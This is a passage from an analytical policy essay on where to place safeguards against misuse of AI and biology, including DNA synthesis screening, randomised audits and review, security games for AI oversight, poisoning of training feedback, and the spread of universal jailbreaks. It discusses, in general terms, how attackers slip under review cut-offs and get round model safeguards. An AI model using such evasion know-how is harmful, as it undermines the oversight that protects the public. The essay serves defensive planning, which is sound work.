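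Anderljung and Hazell also argue that safeguards tend to be less targeted further up the chain. For example, a model that refuses to write about violence can't help a novelist whose plot includes a murder. In network terms, blocking the early links does more harm, much of it to legitimate users. They therefore prefer later safeguards where those are enough, and restrictions on the capability itself where the harm would be severe and other measures are weak.

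The most detailed of these maps concern cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack and uses a public catalogue of attackers' tactics to split each one into steps. For each kind, it estimates how many people attempt it, how often each of them tries, how likely the required steps are to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The maps cover only the steps' chances of success. AI can also increase the number of attackers and attempts, and testing safeguard placements on the maps would not show that increase.

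If 50 attackers each try four times a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, simply multiplying the four factors gives an expected loss of $4 million a year. If AI raises each factor by a fifth, the loss more than doubles. Murray and colleagues found that AI increased the risk in seven of their nine models and that no single factor was the main cause. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

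### Needed steps and alternative steps

An attacker must complete some steps on a pathway but can choose between others. When every step is required, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Four steps that each succeed half the time give an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. A safeguard that halves the chance of any one step therefore halves the overall chance. Reducing one step from 0.8 to 0.4 has the same effect as reducing another from 0.1 to 0.05.

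Each probability has to be the chance of success for someone who has completed the earlier steps, and using the average for all attackers instead can badly understate the risk. Suppose a route has four steps, and half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. The average for each step is 0.5, which implies that about 6% of attackers complete all four. In fact about a third do, because the people who reach the later steps are mostly the skilled ones. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. An attacker who can try a step three times, with an independent 0.5 chance each time, completes it with probability 0.875.

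Because the chances of success at each step multiply, it is also hard to measure how much AI helps. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Those with access to mid-2025 AI models did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, but the models gave no substantial help with the full set. As an invented example, if AI raised the chance of success at each of four required steps from 30 to 40 per cent, the chance of completing all four would roughly triple, from 0.8 to 2.6 per cent. In two groups of 75 people, we would expect about one success without AI and two with it, which is too small a difference for a trial of that size to detect.

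An attacker who has several routes can pick the best one. If three routes succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, a perfect, visible block on the best route reduces the attacker's chance from 0.5 to 0.4. If all three succeed with probability 0.5, blocking one or two of them leaves the chance at 0.5, and blocking all three stops every attempt.

This makes it harder to rank safeguards one at a time. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) collected proposals for preventing AI-enabled biological threats, arranged them by step and judged each on feasibility and impact. They chose seven strategies, including filters on biological design tools and stronger enforcement of existing controls on materials. Such a ranking works well when every step is needed, because each safeguard then removes its own fraction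 of the risk. If the steps are equal alternatives, it would score each safeguard at zero, even if the whole group were worth having.

### One shared step or three alternative routes

Suppose three alternative routes lead to one step that every attacker must take, and the defender has a single safeguard. It detects everyone who passes if it is placed on one of the routes, and detects an attacker with probability q if it is placed on the shared step.

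A safeguard that stays on one of the three routes catches nobody who knows it is there. If the defender moves it among the routes at random, it catches a third of attackers, by the 1/F formula with three links of capacity 1. On the shared step, it catches a fraction q of attackers, even if they all know where it is. The shared step is the better place if q is above 1/3. Dividing the safeguard's time between the shared step and the routes doesn't help, because the result is an average of q and 1/3.

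A detector on a step shared by three equal routes needs to catch only one attacker in three to match a perfect detector that moves at random among the routes. With n equal routes and a moving detector that catches attackers with probability p on the route it covers, the shared-step detector needs a detection probability of p/n to do as well. This threshold is 0.1 with ten routes and perfect detection, and 0.2 with three routes and a detection probability of 0.6. Leaks also lower the threshold. If attackers learn the moving detector's position 40 per cent of the time, a perfect detector moving among three routes catches only a fifth of them, while the shared-step detector does not depend on keeping its position secret.

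With more safeguards, the detection rate q at the shared step must be higher to justify placing one there. With two, the defender can cover two of the three routes at random and catch two thirds of attackers. Keeping one on the shared step and moving the other at random among the routes catches 1 − (2/3) × (1 − q) of attackers if the two detect independently, which is better only if q is above 1/2. With three, the defender can cover all three routes and catch everyone, so placing one on the shared step does as well only if it detects every attacker.

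The case for a fixed placement depends on every attacker having to pass through the shared step. Suppose that q is 0.5 and the defender discovers a fourth route that avoids this step. A safeguard fixed at the shared step now catches no attacker who knows about the new route. The capacities are 2 for the shared step and 1 for the new route, where detection is perfect, so F is 3. The defender should place the safeguard at random, on the shared step two thirds of the time and on the new route one third of the time, which catches a third of attackers.

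### DNA synthesis as a shared step

The best-developed argument about a shared step concerns companies that make DNA to order. These companies can screen orders by checking the requested DNA and the customer's identity before shipping. In an IFP essay, staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, call synthetic DNA "currently the highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain". They and their research partners compared it with more than 200 other points where a defender could intervene.

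They give three reasons for the choice. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires synthetic DNA. An order for it reveals more about a customer's intentions than the purchase of ordinary laboratory equipment does. Only about 200 providers sell longer, gene-length DNA, and around 70 per cent of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

DNA synthesis is a single step on a coarse map, but a finer map shows it as 200 parallel links, one for each provider that might serve the attacker. One perfect inspector moving among the providers at random would catch only 0.5 per cent of attackers who each placed a single order. The step can work as a chokepoint only if most providers do their own screening.

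IFP argues that it is enough for about 80 per cent of companies to screen orders. An attacker who can't tell which companies screen may decide not to order at all, or may place an order and attract police attention. IFP warns against public lists of companies that screen, because they would show attackers which ones to avoid. It prefers legal mandates, under which an attacker has to assume that any provider in the country may screen.

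Its main example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. But if 2 per cent of cars have a transmitter, a career thief who steals 50 has a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one that does, while someone who needs a single DNA order faces the risk only once. IFP's own analysis also suggests that DNA screening works differently, since it finds that raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent makes little difference.

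### Where the 80 per cent comes from

The figure comes from a model that Sentinel Bio built in 2025 with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist. The model is a Markov chain, in which an attacker moves between a few situations, each move having a given probability. Deterrence or the police may stop the attacker before they place an order. Otherwise the attacker chooses a provider, and succeeds if that provider doesn't screen or if its screening fails. If the screening works, the provider may report the attacker to the police. An attacker who is still free and willing can try again.

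IFP found that patchy screening achieves almost nothing, that the benefit grows rapidly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent, and that coverage of 70 to 80 per cent reduces the risk meaningfully. The essay lists the model's steps but not the probabilities behind these results. A footnote calls 80 per cent "more of a target than a threshold" and adds that 85 per cent would be better.

A simplified version, with invented probabilities, shows what the result depends on. Suppose that screening catches 90 per cent of bad orders, and that each failed attempt has an even chance of being the attacker's last, through arrest or discouragement. If x is the share of providers that screen multiplied by 0.9, an attacker who chooses providers at random eventually succeeds with probability

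(1 − x) / (1 − x/2).

The last column of the table shows what happens if, on each attempt, the attacker has an even chance of learning of a provider that doesn't screen.

| Providers that screen | Success if the attacker can't tell who screens | Success if the attacker can tell half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 93% |
| 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 80% | 44% | 78% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

Ambiguity matters a great deal at 80 per cent coverage but not at 100 per cent, because every provider is then covered. The gain from each additional provider grows as coverage rises. Going from 30 to 50 per cent lowers the attacker's chance of success by 13 percentage points, while going from 80 to 100 per cent lowers it by 26. In this version, the last fifth of providers is therefore the most valuable. IFP's model also includes deterrence, which could change that if most attackers already stay away at 80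 per cent. If failed attempts never stopped the attacker, they would eventually succeed at any level of coverage.

The ambiguity in IFP's plan comes from keeping a fixed placement secret. The companies that screen do not change, so a leak stays useful to attackers for a long time.

### The case for screening every order

IFP also wants a legal mandate. It helped to organise a June 2026 open letter asking American legislators to make screening and record-keeping compulsory (published in GEN as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The disagreement is about how much protection partial coverage provides. To those who worry about gaps, one company that doesn't screen is like an open bridge that anyone who knows about it can cross. IFP replies that this view leaves out deterrence and the chance of being caught along the way.

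There is also an economic argument for covering every company, because one that screens bears costs that its competitors can avoid. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, argues that a rule for every company selling to American customers would remove this disadvantage and in effect set a world standard, because foreign companies want access to the American market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, likewise expects market access to spread screening more readily than international negotiation would.

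American law doesn't yet go that far. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and that violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a later administration could revise it.

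NTI wants Congress to cover all suppliers by combining two bipartisan bills, the Senate's S. 3741 and the House's H.R. 10197. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on 31 August and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

The new policy also departs from IFP's advice on secrecy. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Researchers need such a list to comply, but an attacker could also use it to see which companies to avoid. A company that isn't on the list may still screen, so the attacker would have some uncertainty. If the law covered every supplier, a list of those that complied would reveal much less.

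Specialists have welcomed the policy with reservations, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on one in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the agency in charge will have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that companies will extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves other routes to dangerous pathogens open.

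The strongest advocates of guarding this step have become more cautious about how widely it is shared. IFP's essay already named live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint. Five months later, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, for Sentinel Bio, that technical advances had made screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own. They still expect better screening to work, but they have started a programme on other chokepoints and would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust. Wormuth, the president of NTI, also supports mandatory screening as one of several layers of defence. As in the example with the fourth route, a new way round a shared step means the defender has to watch more than one place.

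### Which safeguards can be redrawn

Random placement is useful only if a safeguard is scarce and the defender can move it. An automated filter that checks every request to an AI model isn't scarce and doesn't need to be moved. Once a developer has built it, checking one more request takes few resources, and leaving some requests unchecked at random would only create gaps. A filter does raise false alarms, but that is a reason to limit how strict it is, not how many requests it checks.

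| Safeguard | What limits it | Can the defender redraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated filter on all requests or orders | Mainly false alarms | No need |
| Human review of flagged cases | Staff time | Yes, every day |
| Audits and inspections of suppliers | Staff and money | Yes, for each round |
| Expert testing of a model before release | Expert time | Yes, for each model |
| Legal duty to screen | Political agreement | Only by changing the law |
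| Keeping a model's weights private | Pressure to release them | No, release is permanent |

DNA screening combines checks on sequences with checks on customers. Software checks sequences so cheaply that IFP sees no excuse for skipping any. Customer checks cost more because people do much of the work, but in a study that IFP cites, AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18. As the cost falls, providers have less reason to check only some customers.

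Audits of the providers will remain scarce. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology is to test suppliers and screening services. Suppose there are 50 suppliers and its staff can test ten a year. If they publish the testing order in advance, 40 suppliers know that nobody will test them this year. If they draw the ten at random, each supplier has a 20 per cent chance of being tested. A company that would save $100,000 a year by skipping its checks has a reason to keep doing them if the penalty for being caught is above $500,000.

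Human review of flagged cases works in the same way. If a filter flags 1,000 conversations a day and staff read only the 100 with the highest scores, an attacker who learns roughly where the cut-off lies can stay below it and avoid review. If staff instead read the top 60 and draw the other 40 at random from the remaining 940, each of those 940 has about a 4 per cent chance of review. Some of the more suspicious cases may then go unread, but no flagged conversation is certain to escape review.

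### Security games for AI oversight

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose planning such choices systematically by applying security games, the models behind the airport schedules described earlier, to AI oversight. The attacker would know the defender's probabilities and pick one target. The paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiments.

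They suggest one use at each stage of a model's life. During training, a developer could audit the human feedback that shapes the model, in case someone is corrupting it. Before release, an organisation could divide its reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law. After release, a company with several models could decide which of them should handle which tasks, since attackers will look for tasks assigned to the weaker ones.

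The feedback audit is the closest to the hidden draw, because the attacker has to corrupt the data before the audit without knowing which items the auditors will check. Kim and colleagues argue that the audits must be random, since attackers could learn a regular pattern and avoid it. They admit that attackers usually won't know the whole auditing policy, but as a precaution they assume that attackers do.

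How much a random audit achieves depends on how many items the attacker needs to corrupt. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of the feedback was enough to shift a model's answers. If 100 items out of 10,000 are corrupt and auditors check 200 at random, they have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognise it. They will remove only about two, so the audit can reveal the corruption but will leave most of it in place. Kim and colleagues also cite research on the much larger collections of text used at the start of training, where about 250 corrupt documents were enough however large the collection was. A random check of 200 documents out of ten million would then have only a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one.

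Kim and colleagues list several difficulties. To calculate the best probabilities, the defender needs to know how much harm each successful attack would do. This is hard to estimate when data are noisy and the people supplying feedback may be colluding. Human and AI reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no single way to model both. Records of past attacks are too sparse to show reliably how attackers choose.

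Targets are also harder to define for AI models than for airports. An airport has a known number of terminals, but people give AI models open-ended tasks, and some failures appear only when several models interact. Many tasks have several steps, and Kim and colleagues don't yet know how to represent weaknesses that run across them. A standard security game treats its targets as alternatives, so it doesn't naturally represent steps that an attacker needs to complete together.

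They also want to allocate reviewers based on the risk of rare but extreme failures instead of the average error. A medical model may fail less often than a coding model and still deserve more of the reviewers' time, because each failure can do far more harm.

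## When one success is enough

Suppose five separate routes lead from an AI capability to a serious harm, and the defender has two safeguards, each of which stops everyone on the route it covers. In a flow model where each route can carry one unit, the attacker fills all five routes and three units arrive. The safeguards stop 40 per cent of the flow whether their placement is fixed or random.

This means 40 per cent less harm only if misuse satisfies five assumptions of the flow models. Harm must grow in proportion to the amount that gets through. When a route is blocked, the attacker must lose only what was on it. The attacker must be able to divide effort as finely as they like. Whatever leaves an intermediate point must first have arrived there. The defender must care only about the average result. Any of these assumptions can fail, which sometimes helps the attacker and sometimes the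 defender.

### Harm that does not add up

Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs only one route to work, and a second success may add little. A smuggler, by contrast, gains from each lorry that crosses the border, so getting three out of five across delivers three fifths of the cargo.

If the defender chooses two of the five routes at random, with all ten pairs equally likely, each route has a safeguard 40 per cent of the time. An attacker who tries one route fails with probability 0.4. If he tries two at once, he fails only if both have safeguards, which happens with probability 0.1. If he tries three, he can't fail, because at least one has no safeguard. No other distribution gives the defender a better guarantee against an attacker who tries two routes, because the attacker can also pick his pair at random, and it will then match the defender's one time in ten however the defender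 chooses.

In the flow models, an attacker who spread his flow over several routes still lost whatever he had put on the blocked ones. When one success is enough, those losses don't matter to him. The safeguards still stop an average of 1.2 out of three simultaneous attempts on different routes, or 40 per cent, but they prevent none of the harm because at least one attempt always gets through. The attempts need not come from one attacker, since three people acting independently have the same effect if they happen to take different routes.

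Additional safeguards also become more valuable as more routes are covered. When attacks come through three routes at once, three randomly placed safeguards stop all three attacks with probability 0.1, four do so with probability 0.4, and five always do, so the fifth safeguard prevents more harm than the first four together.

But in many kinds of misuse, each success adds to the total harm. Murray and colleagues express the risk from cyberattacks as expected economic damage per year, which makes sense when each attack hits a different victim. If 100 criminals each take one of the five routes and would all do equal damage, random placement stops 40 of them on average and prevents 40 per cent of the damage, while a fixed placement they all know stops none. The proportional premise is therefore reasonable for fraud or ransomware, and it fails mainly for harms that a single success can cause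 in full.

### When one detection ends the campaign

Trying several routes at once also gives the defender more chances to detect the attacker. If the police arrest him as soon as any safeguard detects him, he succeeds only if all his routes are open. The probability that at least one safeguard detects him is 0.4 with one route, 0.7 with two and 0.9 with three.

| Routes tried at once | Chance that all are blocked | Chance of at least one detection | Success if a detection stops only that route | Success if a detection ends the campaign |
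|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Against two safeguards, the attacker should try at least three routes if a detection stops him only on that route, but only one if any detection ends the whole attack. Lin and colleagues assume the first case in their model of several targets. The attacker's payoffs add up across routes, so he can decide about each target separately. If one detection could end the whole attack, he would have to weigh each extra target against the risk it added to all the others.

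Most real cases lie in between. Say that a detection, on however many routes, ends the campaign with probability r, and otherwise costs the attacker only the blocked routes. His chance of success is then

- 0.6 with one route
- 0.9 − 0.6r with two routes
- 1 − 0.9r with three routes.

The attacker does best with three routes if r, the chance that a detection ends the campaign, is below 1/3, with two if r is between 1/3 and 1/2, and with one if r is higher. The defender therefore doesn't need every detection to lead to an arrest. If investigators can end more than half of the campaigns they detect, the attacker has no reason to try more than one route, and random placement again stops him 40 per cent of the time.

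For an AI developer, r may be small. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer's model, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The developer suspends the account of a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then warns the user and finally bans the account. A human reviews the worst incidents and reports them to the authorities.

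Only the report is likely to end a campaign. A banned user can try to open another account, so Clymer and colleagues treat a ban as a delay. In their scheme, one group of testers tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts, and the developer measures how long this takes. A second group tries to get dangerous answers out of the model. These testers keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned them, the developer adds the measured delay to their recorded time.

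A detection blocks only one route if the harm occurs before anyone acts on the alert. Spreading out is therefore most likely to backfire on slow projects, where investigators have weeks or months between the first detection and the last step.

### Attempts that cannot be divided

In the flow models, an attacker can split one unit of traffic equally across the five routes. If the defender sees this split, two safeguards stop 0.4 units and 0.6 gets through. Random placement also lets 0.6 through on average, consistent with the result in Theorem 1 that a hidden random draw does as well as seeing the flow.

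A single attempt has to take one route. A defender who sees which route it takes can put a safeguard there and stop it for certain, while random placement stops it 40 per cent of the time. The equality fails because its proof replaces a random choice among flows with their average, which would put a fifth of an attempt on each route, and a single attempt can't be divided.

Random placement is no worse than before, since it still stops 40 per cent. The defender simply has more to gain from intelligence. If there is a chance s that the defender learns the route in time and places the safeguards at random otherwise, the chance of stopping the attempt is

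s + 0.4 × (1 − s).

With s = 0.5, this is 0.7. In the flow model, the same intelligence adds nothing against an attacker who spreads his traffic evenly. An organisation that used the theorem to choose between investigators and randomised inspections would therefore undervalue the investigators.

An attacker can divide his time and money between routes, even though he can't divide a single attempt. Whether he should depends on how much he can achieve with part of them. Suppose his full effort gives him a 30 per cent chance of completing a route that has no safeguard. Against random placement, concentrating on one route gives him an overall chance of 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent. The table compares this with splitting his effort equally over three routes, assuming that a detection stops only the route where it happens and that his chances on different open routes are independent.

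| Chance of completing an open route with a third of the effort | Overall chance with three routes | Overall chance with one route and full effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 17% | 18% |
| 20% | 32% | 18% |

The earlier result, in which three routes guaranteed success, assumed that the attacker could pursue each of them as well as he could pursue one. That may be true of a well-funded group. A lone amateur working on a difficult laboratory project probably has to concentrate on one route, because doing a third of the necessary work on each is likely to produce nothing. For tasks where a little effort can achieve a lot, such as sending fraudulent messages, an attacker loses little by dividing his effort among routes.

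The attacker may also switch routes partway through, which neither the fixed-route model nor the re-routable one fully allows. If a chatbot refuses to help halfway through a project, he keeps his notes, skills and equipment and can continue with a textbook or another chatbot, even if he had never planned to use either.

If he can switch routes once without losing his progress, the two safeguards stop him only when they cover both his first and second routes, which happens with probability 0.1. If he can switch twice, he always gets through. These probabilities are the same as if he tried two or three routes at once.

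An attacker can switch routes only if he remains free after being detected and can carry his work over to the new route. Both conditions are plausible when an AI model refuses to answer a question, but less plausible when a DNA supplier reports an order to the police or when equipment for one method is useless for another. Safeguards on late, physical steps are therefore closer to the fixed-route model than safeguards on early requests for information are.

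### Information that attackers can copy

Conservation of flow means that one lorry can't become five at a junction, but one set of instructions can become any number of copies.

If five people look for the same instructions along five different routes and safeguards stop two of them, three units of information continue towards the target in a flow model. In reality, the three people who succeed can send copies to the other two, so all five can continue even though the safeguards stopped 40 per cent of the searches.

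Capacity limits may not constrain an attacker either. If a developer halves the number of requests each user can make in a day, the flow through that link halves, but a patient user can save the answers and have the same collection a little later. The limit may not even slow him down. In the example of Clymer and colleagues, experts judge that an amateur attacker would gain nothing from more than three successful requests a day, because the rest of the project takes up his time. A limit of ten a day would then not affect him.

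Methods of getting round safeguards spread in the same way. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on almost any question and needs no skill to use. Clymer and colleagues point out that the people who find and share such methods need not intend any harm. One discovery can therefore open a route for every attacker who hears about it.

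The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also reports that experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Finding a universal jailbreak is becoming harder for some models, but copying one is still easy.

Some of the network analysis still holds when information can be copied. If the defender blocks every link of a cut, no information gets through, so there is nothing to copy. But blocking only part of the flow does not necessarily leave the attacker with proportionally less. In the example, the defender must either put safeguards on all five routes to information or look for a later step where conservation holds. Materials, laboratory time and skilled labour are used up, so capacities are more meaningful for them.

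Copies of a jailbreak can also stop working. The hypothetical developer pays people who report jailbreaks, buys others on the black market and updates its models every 24 hours to resist the ones it knows about. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers still had months of work to do, so a developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be in time.

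### Judging by the worst outcomes

If the attacker knows where fixed safeguards are, switching to random placement reduces the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 100 to 60 per cent. This cuts expected harm by 40 per cent, which is an improvement for a defender who wants to minimise average harm, but one who cares mainly about disasters might see no improvement.

Conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst share of outcomes, makes this precise. If the share is 1 − α, it equals

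minimum over ζ [ ζ + (average excess of the loss over ζ) / (1 − α) ],

where ζ (zeta) is a trial cut-off and losses below it count as no excess. For the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, α is 0.95. Let a catastrophe cost 100 and happen with probability 0.6. A cut-off of 0 gives 60/0.05 = 1,200, and a cut-off of 100 gives 100, which is the minimum. If the catastrophe is certain, the result is also 100. In both cases, every outcome in the worst 5 per cent is a catastrophe, so cutting the probability from 100 to 60 per cent counts for nothing.

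The measure starts to fall only when the probability drops below 5 per cent. At 2 per cent, it is 2/0.05 = 40. With three safeguards on the five routes, a single attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and with four, 20 per cent. By this measure, the first four safeguards do not reduce the risk, and the fifth reduces it from 100 to 0.

#### Can randomising help a cautious defender?

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, ask when a random choice can reduce risk for someone who has no opponent. They find that, for most common measures of risk, it can't reduce risk when the probabilities are known, but it sometimes can when they are unknown and the decision-maker prepares for the worst.

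They illustrate this with an urn of red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 if they don't. In the worst case, every ball is the colour the player named, and the player is certain to lose. A player who chooses the colour by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average, whatever the proportions.

A defender who doesn't know which route the attacker will take is in a similar position. But the player with the coin still loses $1 half the time, so the worst 5 per cent of outcomes are as bad as before. Delage and colleagues prove only that, for each measure in a broad class, randomising helps in at least one problem.

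Random placement helps a defender who looks at the worst 5 per cent of outcomes when coverage is nearly complete. With 39 safeguards for 40 routes, a fixed placement leaves one route that an informed attacker can use every time. If the defender chooses the open route at random, a single attempt succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time, and the conditional value at risk falls from 100 to 50.

Sadana and Delage (2023) provide the most direct experiments. In their model, the defender blocks one link in a small network and the attacker sees which one. They generated 100 cases for each of several levels of uncertainty about link capacities. When the defender knew the probabilities of the capacities, a fixed plan was best in all 100 cases. At the highest level of uncertainty, a random plan was strictly better in 22 cases. The gain was below 1 per cent in 14 of these and averaged 4.67 per cent in the other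 eight.

They then tested each plan from those eight cases on 100,000 newly simulated sets of capacities. The random plans had a lower conditional value at risk every time, by 19 per cent on average. This suggests that randomising can protect a defender who plans with too little data. The result is weak evidence about catastrophes, however, because the experiments used α = 0.05. At that setting, conditional value at risk averages the worst 95 per cent of outcomes, so it is close to an ordinary average.

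#### How much the objection matters

When the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, a cautious defender has no reason to prefer the fixed placement. The worst-5-per-cent measure is 100 for both placements, and the average loss is lower for the random one. A defender can also combine the two measures, as *Risk-Averse Bi-Level Stochastic Network Interdiction Model for Cyber-Security Risk Management* (2019) does for the placement of countermeasures in a computer network. Its objective is a weighted sum of the expected loss and the expected loss in the most damaging scenarios. With equal weights, the fixed placement in the five-route example scores 100 and the random one scores 80.

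The result also depends on whether outcomes are counted by attempt or by year. The 60 per cent is the chance of catastrophe once someone makes an attempt. If there is a 4 per cent chance of one attempt in any year, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent with the fixed placement and 2.4 per cent with the random one. Random placement then cuts the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of years by 40 per cent, from 80 to 48, though it does not reduce the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of attempts. For a government planning its budget, years are probably the more natural unit.

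Caution matters more when the routes lead to harms of different sizes. Suppose one of the five routes causes a harm of 100 and the other four cause a harm of 10 each, and the attacker makes one attempt wherever he expects to do the most damage. To minimise the average harm, the defender should cover the dangerous route with probability 0.93 and divide the remaining coverage equally among the others. The expected harm is then 7.3 on every route. But an attacker who takes the dangerous route succeeds 7.3 per cent of the time, so the worst 5 per cent of outcomes are all harms of 100.

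If the defender instead fixes one safeguard on the dangerous route and moves the other at random among the remaining four, the expected harm rises only to 7.5, and no outcome is worse than 10. A cautious defender should accept this small increase in the average. The reason to fix a safeguard here is the size of the harm, since the dangerous route is not a step that every attacker must take.

### What developers estimate instead

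The example safety case doesn't describe a flow through a network. Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly risk from one kind of misuse as

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

The average is over the different amounts of time attackers are willing to spend. The developer estimates this risk with and without its AI assistant. The difference is the assistant's *uplift*, the risk it adds.

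The calculation treats safeguards as a delay to the attacker. The developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes. If evading the safeguards takes an attacker E extra days, his chance of success after t + E days equals his chance after t days without safeguards.

In an invented example, evading the safeguards takes an attacker two days for every day of useful work, so the attacker needs three months to do what would take one month without safeguards.

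| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with the assistant, no safeguards | Success with the assistant and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Three months | 30% | 0 | 10% | 2% |
| Six months | 20% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.4% | 8% | 1.6% |

If there is one attempt every two years and each success causes $10 billion in damage, the expected loss is $20 million a year without the assistant, $400 million with an unprotected assistant and $80 million with a protected one. Every one of the safeguards can be beaten, but they reduce the uplift from $380 million to $60 million a year because most attackers give up before beating them.

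This calculation avoids some of the problems with flows. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so a partial attempt does no harm. The calculation can account for copied information by using a shorter evasion time, provided the red team can find and buy the same jailbreaks as an attacker. But it still adds up expected damage and compares the total with a limit, so it doesn't give extra weight to the worst outcomes. It also assumes that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that the attempts are independent. A newly shared jailbreak could break both assumptions by encouraging more people to try and helping them all at once. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and propose choosing figures that err on the side of overestimating risk.

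Some inputs are much harder to estimate than others. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one kind of attack, the experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities of success. A red team can measure how long it takes to get past a filter, but not how many people will try or how much harm one of them would do.

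The model also covers only one route to harm, so it leaves out the attacker's choice of route. The developer must argue separately that the assistant adds no serious risk through any other. Clymer and colleagues say this is difficult when there are many routes, because a test set may not represent them all. They suggest testing a task that is especially easy or close to legitimate work, reasoning that attackers who can't get help with that task probably can't get help with the others.

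Safeguard placement can still affect the expected loss through the chance of success. Suppose every attacker in the example must later take one of the five routes, and other organisations place perfect safeguards on two of those routes at random. If each attacker makes one attempt on one route, the expected loss with the assistant falls by 40 per cent, from $80 million to $48 million. The loss without the assistant falls too, from $20 million to $12 million, because the safeguards also stop attackers who never used AI. The uplift is then $36 million. A developer that reported only this figure would leave out part of the safeguards' benefit.

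The time-based argument is weakest for harms that an attacker can cause quickly, with only a few requests. A developer who takes a month to respond is then too late, and a few extra hours of work may not deter anyone. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open question.

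## Repeated attempts and attackers who learn

An attacker who loses little when a safeguard stops him can try again. Suppose, as in the previous section, that five routes lead to the harm and the defender has two safeguards, each of which stops everyone on its route. The attacker makes up to three attempts, one after another, and loses nothing if one fails. The table gives the probability that at least one attempt has succeeded.

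| Defender's policy | What the attacker does | After one attempt | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed placement that the attacker knows | Takes an open route | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden placement, drawn once and kept | Switches routes after each failure | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Hidden placement, drawn once and kept | Repeats the same route | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Placement redrawn before each attempt | Switches or repeats | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.936 |

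If the defender draws a placement once and keeps it, an attacker who switches routes between attempts does as well as one who tries the same number of routes at once. If the defender redraws before each attempt, each attempt fails with probability 0.4, so three attempts all fail with probability 0.4³ = 0.064.

Over three attempts, redrawing the placement therefore lowers the attacker's chance of success from 1 to 0.936 if he switches routes, but raises it from 0.6 to 0.936 if he repeats the same one. The defender can't count on repetition, because an attacker who knows that the placement stays the same has no reason to return to a route where a safeguard has stopped him, unless it is the only route he can use.

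A defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect should redraw the placement before each attempt. Redrawing holds any attacker's chance of succeeding at least once to 0.6 in one attempt, 0.84 in two and 0.936 in three. No policy can guarantee lower figures, because an attacker who picks one of the five routes at random before each attempt has these chances whatever the defender does.

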